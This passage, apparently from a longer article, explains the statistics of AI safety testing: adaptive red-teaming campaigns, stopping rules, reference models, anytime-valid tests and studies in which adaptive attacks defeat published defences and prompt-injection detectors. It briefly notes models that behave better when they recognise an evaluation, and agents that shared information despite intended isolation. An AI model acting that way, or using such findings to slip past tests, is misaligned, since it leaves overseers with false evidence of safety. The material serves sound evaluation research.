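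Developers can sometimes come closer to the condition by erasing an agent's memory and restoring its environment after each task, so that every task starts from the same history. The failure rate per task then applies to each new task, provided the new tasks resemble those in the test. These resets do not prevent a person from remembering the answers and combining them elsewhere.

Limiting leakage also makes a model less useful. Glukhov and colleagues propose a mechanism that gives the model's real response with probability t and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as an empty string. To keep each answer's expected leakage to at most ε, t can be no higher than ε divided by the leakage of the most revealing response. If an empty response has no value, the model keeps only a fraction t of its usefulness.

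For example, suppose the most revealing query would leak 0.5 on average, and the provider wants to leak at most 0.1 in total over 100 answers. Even if D is zero, each answer can leak only 0.001, so the model can give a real response only 0.2% of the time, or an average of 0.2 real responses per 100 questions. Allowing 1,000 questions would not help, because t would fall tenfold and the expected number of real responses would still be 0.2. Applying the mechanism only to sensitive topics would leave most users unaffected, but the provider would have to know which questions could contribute to a forbidden answer. It would also have to know what people already believe, since the leakage depends on that.

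Glukhov and colleagues also prove that under any mechanism that keeps leakage below ε, an honest user can learn at most ε plus two other amounts from a response. One is how uncertain the answer to the user's question would remain for someone with the attacker's knowledge of the forbidden subject. The other is how much the response reveals about harmless answers to the forbidden question. A cookery question can still get a full answer under a strict leakage limit, but a vaccine researcher whose question largely overlaps with forbidden knowledge about a virus may learn very little.

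## How adaptive red-teaming breaks the independence assumption

Adaptive red-teamers learn from each attempt to make a model fail, as real attackers do, so their tests are more realistic than a fixed list of prompts. But what they learn from one attempt changes the probability that the next will succeed, so the trials are not independent. Independence can fail in five ways, which need different corrections.

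### Five ways in which independence fails

Adaptive red-teaming breaks independence most obviously by making later attempts depend on earlier ones. Suppose a tester sends 100 probes to a model and rewrites each one after reading the last reply. If an early reply contains a useful hint, every later probe has a better chance of success. If the tester starts with a hopeless idea and keeps refining it, the model may refuse all 100 probes for the same reason, in which case the last 90 refusals add little information to the first 10.

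Testers also look at the results to decide when to stop. The trials may then be independent, but the number of trials depends on their results. A tester who stops at the first failure and reports one failure in N attempts will report 4.7% on average for a model that fails 1% of the time, because a few very short runs produce very high rates. Stopping when the results look good makes the failure rate seem too low. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1%, a tester can plan 299 trials and allow no failures, 473 and allow at most one, or 628 and allow at most two. If the tester tries all three in turn, extending the test whenever the model has too many failures, a model that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 9.3% chance of passing instead of 5%. With no limit on extensions, it would be certain to pass eventually.

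A third problem arises when testers score the best attack on the same requests they used to select it. Suppose they try 50 attacks on the same 50 requests, and each attack really works on 10% of such requests. If the results are independent, the best attack will typically appear to work on 20%. Scoring the chosen attack on fresh requests removes this error.

Retesting a patched model on the same prompts makes it look safer than it is. Suppose a model fails on eight of 1,000 prompts, and the developer's patch blocks only those eight. The same test now shows no failures, which would normally give an upper bound of 0.30%, but the failure rate on new prompts is still about 0.8%. This is the test-set reuse problem again, so the patched model needs fresh prompts. Pooling failure-free trials from several versions does not help either, because 900 such trials of last week's model may be weak evidence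 about today's.

Finally, supposedly separate runs can share information. If one red team passes its notes to the next, the second team continues the first team's work, so the two runs count as one. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 AI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during an evaluation in which OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Testers therefore have to check that runs shared no information before counting them as independent.

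### Counting campaigns instead of probes

Kaur handles the dependence between attempts in adaptive red-teaming by counting the whole campaign, from a fresh start to its stopping point, as one trial. An expert who sends 100 probes, basing each one on the last, has run one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared state. Kaur warns that counting probes as trials is the most likely way for evaluators to misuse her framework in their own favour.

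Suppose ten separate campaigns of 100 probes each produce no failures. If q is the chance that a campaign produces at least one failure, the 95% upper bound is the solution of

(1 − q)^10 = 0.05, which gives q = 26%.

Treating the 1,000 probes as independent would instead give an upper bound of 0.30% per probe. For a new campaign of 100 probes, this is equivalent to the bound from the ten campaigns, because 100 independent probes with a failure rate of 0.30% have a 26% chance of at least one failure. The two bounds differ for campaigns of other lengths. For ten probes, the per-probe bound implies a risk of at most 3%, but the risk could be as high as 26% if successful attackers succeed within their first few probes. For 200 probes, the per-probe bound implies a risk of at most 45%, while the ten campaigns give no upper bound because none of them went past 100 probes.

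The 0.30% figure can also be far too low as a failure rate per probe. Suppose a quarter of campaigns immediately find a weakness and then get failures on 40% of their probes, while the other campaigns find nothing. The average failure rate per probe is then 10%, but ten campaigns in a row will all find nothing 5.6% of the time.

Counting campaigns instead of individual probes greatly increases the testing needed. Reducing the upper bound to 1% would take 299 clean campaigns, or 29,900 probes, which is feasible for an automated attacker but not for human experts. The bound also applies only to campaigns like the ones in the test. Ten campaigns by one operator, for example, sample only that operator's skill, and a better attacker could succeed much more often.

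### When a clean campaign is evidence of safety

An upper bound on a campaign's success rate is not yet evidence that the model is safe, because the attackers may simply have been bad at their job. Kaur therefore compares two probabilities. One, q₁, is the chance that the procedure produces a failure when the model is unsafe, and the other, q₀, is the chance that it does so when the model's risk is acceptable. The likelihood ratio of n clean campaigns is

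Λ = [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n.

This is the formula for a clean benchmark with the two failure rates replaced by q₁ and q₀. If q₁ and q₀ are equal, Λ is 1 and clean results leave the odds unchanged, however many campaigns the testers run. A clean campaign is evidence of safety only if q₁ is higher than q₀.

The first four rows of the table use rates that Kaur chose for illustration, and the last applies the same formula to a weak attacker. Each bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe.

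| Procedure | q₁ | q₀ | Clean trials | Evidence of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | 0.1% | 0.05% | 520 prompts | 0.38 bits |
| Campaign that rarely succeeds on safe models | 90% | 10% | 1 campaign | 3.17 bits |
| Campaign that succeeds on most models | 90% | 85% | 5 campaigns | 2.92 bits |
| Campaign that succeeds equally on all models | 90% | 90% | Any number | 0 bits |
| Campaign that seldom succeeds at all | 5% | 1% | 10 campaigns | 0.60 bits |

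One clean campaign of the second kind divides the odds by nine. The fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same. The third and fourth rows show that a high attack success rate on unsafe models is not enough, because the same attack may work on almost every model. Although q₁ is 90% in both the second and third rows, five clean campaigns in the third are weaker evidence than one in the second.

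To estimate q₁, testers must run the same procedure against a reference model they know to be unsafe. Medical laboratories similarly check a test on a sample known to contain the disease. Kaur says that AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red-teaming succeeds on them. Without that figure, readers cannot tell whether a campaign found no failures because the model is safe or because the attack was weak.

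Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model that testers already know to be acceptable. If they can only put an upper bound on q₀, they can still calculate a lower bound on the strength of the evidence. Small samples weaken the result considerably. Suppose a procedure succeeds in nine of ten campaigns against an unsafe reference model and in one of ten against an acceptable one. The estimates are 90% and 10%, but the one-sided 95% bounds are 61% for q₁ (lower) and 39% for q₀ (upper). At those bounds, a clean campaign would provide only 0.62 bits of evidence instead of 3.17, and it would take 11 clean campaigns instead of three to cut the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of 100.

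The reference model may also be easier to attack than the target. If developers make it by removing a model's refusals, almost any procedure will succeed on it, including one that would miss a subtler problem. Kaur raises a related concern about models that recognise an evaluation and behave better during it. If the target does this but the reference model doesn't, the measured q₁ is too high and a clean campaign is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

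Kaur leaves open how much adaptive attackers can reduce the effort needed to test for very rare harms. A skilled search might need far fewer trials than random prompts, which would let testers examine harms too rare for any fixed benchmark of practical size to detect. Kaur considers this the most important open question about her limits, and says they would change if someone demonstrated such a reduction.

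### Tests that stay valid whenever they stop

Counting campaigns does not solve the stopping problem, because testers can still watch the results and stop when they like what they see. Statisticians handle this with anytime-valid methods, which keep their stated error probability however often testers look at the data and whenever they stop. Many of these methods take the form of a betting game.

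Suppose a tester wants to show that a model fails less than 1% of the time. The tester starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and bets against the claim that the failure rate is 1% or more:

1. Before each trial, the tester chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1.01. The choice can depend on all the earlier results.
2. The tester runs the trial and records X = 1 for a failure or X = 0 for a pass.
3. The tester multiplies the capital by 1 + λ(0.01 − X), so a pass raises it slightly and a failure cuts it sharply.
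4. If the capital reaches 20, the tester concludes that the failure rate is below 1%. Otherwise the tester can continue or give up.

If the chance of failure is at least 1% on every trial, regardless of earlier results, the expected value of the multiplier is never above 1, so the tester cannot expect to make money. By Ville's inequality, a capital process like this, which starts at 1 and never becomes negative, has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. For example, if the tester always stops on reaching 20, the expected final capital is at least 20 times the chance of getting there. The expected final capital can't be more than 1, so that chance is at most 1/20, or 5%.

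The stake determines how the test handles failures. At the maximum stake, a single failure wipes out the capital, but 299 clean trials bring it to 20, the same number of trials that a test planned in advance would need. With a stake of 0.5, each pass multiplies the capital by 1.005 and each failure multiplies it by 0.505. The tester then needs 601 clean trials, or 739 trials if one of them is a failure. A test planned in advance to allow one failure would need 473. The smaller stake requires more trials than the planned test, but it lets the tester continue after a failure without raising the chance of a false conclusion.

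To get a confidence interval, the tester plays a separate game against every possible failure rate and keeps the rates for which the game's total has never reached 20. The tester can update the interval after each trial, and the chance that it ever excludes the true rate is at most 5%. Statisticians call a series of intervals with this property a confidence sequence.

### Sequential methods for language models

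Several researchers applied these ideas to language models in 2026. *CELEUS* (2026) describes a way to evaluate a model on a fixed pool of questions when answers are expensive to grade. A cheaper model first predicts the score on every question. The evaluator then picks questions at random, one at a time, giving higher probability to those whose predicted scores are likely to be wrong. After each answer, the method adjusts the predicted average by the prediction error on that question, divided by the product of the pool size and the probability of picking that question. This keeps the estimate right on average even though the choices depend on earlier results. In experiments, the method reached the required precision with 54–62% fewer graded answers than the methods it was compared with.

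The guarantee covers the average over the pool and, with an added margin, the average over the population the pool was randomly drawn from. That margin depends on the size of the pool, so grading more of its questions doesn't reduce it. With 1,000 questions in the pool and half of the 5% error probability reserved for this step, the margin is 4.7 percentage points. This may be acceptable for a test of general ability, but it is far too wide for a safety test in which failures should occur less than once in a thousand outputs.

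Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use earlier models' results to predict which questions a new model will get right, and choose questions that should narrow the confidence sequence fastest. The sequence narrows more slowly when the predictions are poor or when some questions have a very small probability of being chosen, because in the second case the tester has to place smaller bets to keep the capital from becoming negative. In Hsu and Shekhar's preliminary experiments, choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better than choosing adaptively, so adaptive selection can be valid without reducing the number of questions needed.

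Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, applies sequential testing to a single prompt. The system samples answers until it can show that the failure rate for that prompt is acceptable or unacceptable, or until it runs out of samples and gives no answer. If r̂ is the observed failure rate after n samples, the upper bound is

r̂ + √(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ)/(2n)),

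where δ is the permitted error probability. After 1,000 samples with no failures and a δ of 5%, the bound is 5.5%, about 18 times the 0.30% from the exact zero-failure calculation. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% would take about 32,000 clean samples, compared with 299 in the betting game at its maximum stake. An anytime-valid method can therefore be a poor choice for rare failures if it relies on a general-purpose inequality. The method also assumes that the sampled answers are independent, so it does not cover a user who rewrites the prompt.

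*CELEUS* and the method of Hsu and Shekhar both require the tester to know the probability of choosing each question. A program can record these probabilities, but a human red-teamer has no list of every possible next prompt and its probability. Without them, testers cannot correct the results of an adaptive search to estimate the average failure rate over a wider population.

### What a clean adaptive record does bound

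A variant of the betting game shows what testers can still conclude without known probabilities. Let p_t be the chance that attempt t produces a failure, given everything that happened before it. Nobody knows these chances, but imagine a capital that grows by a factor of e^(p_t) after each pass and falls to zero after a failure. The expected multiplier is

(1 − p_t) × e^(p_t),

which is never above 1, so Ville's inequality applies. After n clean attempts, the capital is e^(p₁ + … + pₙ). The chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. With 95% confidence, the sum of the p_t is therefore below the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3, and their average is below 3/n.

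This is the rule of three again, and it holds even when each attempt depends on the earlier ones. For the ten clean campaigns, 0.30% is a valid upper bound on the average chance of failure at the 1,000 points where the testers made an attempt. It does not bound the failure rate in future campaigns, because a new attacker may reach a point that none of the ten did, where the next attempt has an even chance of causing a failure. Developers face the same difficulty when they sum errors over an agent's steps.

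Anytime-valid methods can therefore correct for early stopping, and for adaptive selection when the selection probabilities are known, but they cannot show how easily a different attacker would find a weakness the testers missed.

### How much adapting helps an attacker

If attackers gained nothing from earlier results, testers could replace adaptive campaigns with independent attempts and use ordinary confidence intervals. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind compared adaptive and independent attacks on systems that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They gave an automated attacker up to ten turns on each of 100 harmful requests and repeated this with 20 random seeds per request. After each turn, the attacker learned whether it had avoided detection and whether the model had given a harmful answer.

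For comparison, they calculated what independent attempts would achieve. If M of the 20 seeds succeed on the first turn, the estimated chance of at least one success in T independent first turns is

1 − (1 − M/20)^T.

For instance, four successes in 20 attempts give an estimated 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Averaged over the 100 requests, independent repetition did better than the adaptive procedure for every number of turns above one. Kramár and colleagues then improved the attacker's instructions, which raised its first-turn success rate from 20% to 26%, but independent repetition still did better.

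The formula slightly underestimates independent repetition, which makes the result stronger. If each attempt at a request has a 5% chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 40% of the time. The formula gives 34% on average, partly because it gives zero whenever none of the 20 first attempts succeeds. The result may arise because an adaptive attacker stays close to its first idea, while fresh starts produce different ones. When Kramár and colleagues showed the attacker successes and failures from other seeds, it beat independent repetition, but by a negligible margin. These results come from one attacker design in one field, and another attacker might use the feedback better.

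Adapting can also make an attacker's attempts more alike. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained one language model to attack another and rewarded the attacker only for success. Tava measured diversity by converting attacks into numerical representations of their meaning and calculating the average distance between attacks on the same request. The table gives this distance as a share of its value before training. The success rates are for attacks on the original target model.

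| Version of the experiment | Diversity after 12 rounds of attacker training | Diversity after 24 rounds | Successful attacks after 24 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model also trained | 0.891 | 0.552 | 84% |
| Target model unchanged | 0.496 | 0.519 | 67% |
| Target model also trained, attacker trained at half the rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 53% |

The attacker improved greatly from its pre-training success rate of about 4%, while its attacks became less varied. Attacks that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than others, so training favored repetition. In the first version of the experiment, more than 80% of the attacks in the last few rounds began with the same four words.

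If a developer later reports that a patched model resisted hundreds of attacks, but almost all of them are variations on one idea, the attacks form a cluster and the effective sample size is much smaller than the number of attacks. However, Tava ran each version only once, used 26 requests to measure diversity, and relied on an automated grader that nobody had checked against human judgements. The results after round 12 are exploratory. Attacks also grew longer during training, and adjusting for length raised the final diversity figures to 0.68, 0.57 and 0.84.

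### Fixed tests against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two of the defences, attacks from a fixed benchmark had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues checked the successes by hand to rule out attacks that had only fooled the grader. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants, who broke the defences in every scenario.

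*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports smaller differences for attacks hidden in material that an AI agent reads. The average attack success rate across several defences rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones on one model, and by 11.5 percentage points on another. Each defence's rate is that of the most successful attack in the set. Trying more attacks would raise that maximum even if none were adaptive, so the size of each set affects the gap. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), a detector flagged none of 50 harmful requests on either of two models once attackers adapted to it.

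*AutoDojo* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks also succeeded against most defences that had stopped a fixed attack. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time even with no defence, so any defence would appear to work against it. In Kaur's terms, q₁ and q₀ are both close to zero, so a clean result provides almost no evidence about the defence. In a few cases, mostly against weak defences, adaptive attacks succeeded less often than the fixed attack. An adaptive test therefore doesn't always measure the worst case, and testers should also run fixed attacks.

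These findings are compatible with the Gemini study because the two studies used different baselines. In the Gemini study, Kramár and colleagues compared an attacker who learns from feedback with the same attacker starting afresh each time. Nasr and colleagues compared attackers who knew the defence and had large computing budgets with older or weaker attacks. The gap they found combines the effects of knowing the defence, making more attempts and learning from each reply. Kramár and colleagues isolated the last of these effects and found no benefit from it in their setting.

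If that result holds more widely, testers could design a strong attacker for a particular defence and run it many times, starting fresh each time. Each run would count as a separate trial for that attacker. Nobody has shown that this works for the best human red-teamers, who can change their whole approach after a surprising reply.

### Finding flaws or estimating rates

Many red-teamers would object that they are not trying to estimate a rate. Their job is to find weaknesses so that developers can fix them, and independent repetition may take time away from looking for new ones. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study, one practitioner called the work a hard exploration problem. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that fixed tests are useful for comparisons but argues that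 red-teaming should also discover new failures. It measures how many confirmed weaknesses a method finds per unit of time, how many of six threat categories they cover, and how often they recur in independent trials.

Nasr and colleagues hold that a defence is not robust if any adaptive attack defeats it, so one confirmed success is enough to show this and no confidence interval is needed. The case for this view is strong when the search for an attack succeeds, and Kaur's calculation supports it. If a procedure has a false positive probability of ε, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable of the harmful output by 1/ε. With an ε of 1%, the odds rise a hundredfold.

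A developer who presents an unsuccessful search as evidence of safety is making a claim about the rate at which that search would have succeeded on an unsafe model. Rates also matter after a success, because a flaw that appears in half of all attempts is more urgent than an equally harmful one that appears once in a million. Measuring how often a weakness recurs also depends on counting independent trials.

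Red teams can search freely at first, then write down the procedure that worked best on a known-unsafe model and stop changing it. Running that procedure from fresh starts on both that model and the target gives the counts needed to interpret a clean result. Meanwhile, the team continues its free search for weaknesses that the fixed procedure would miss.
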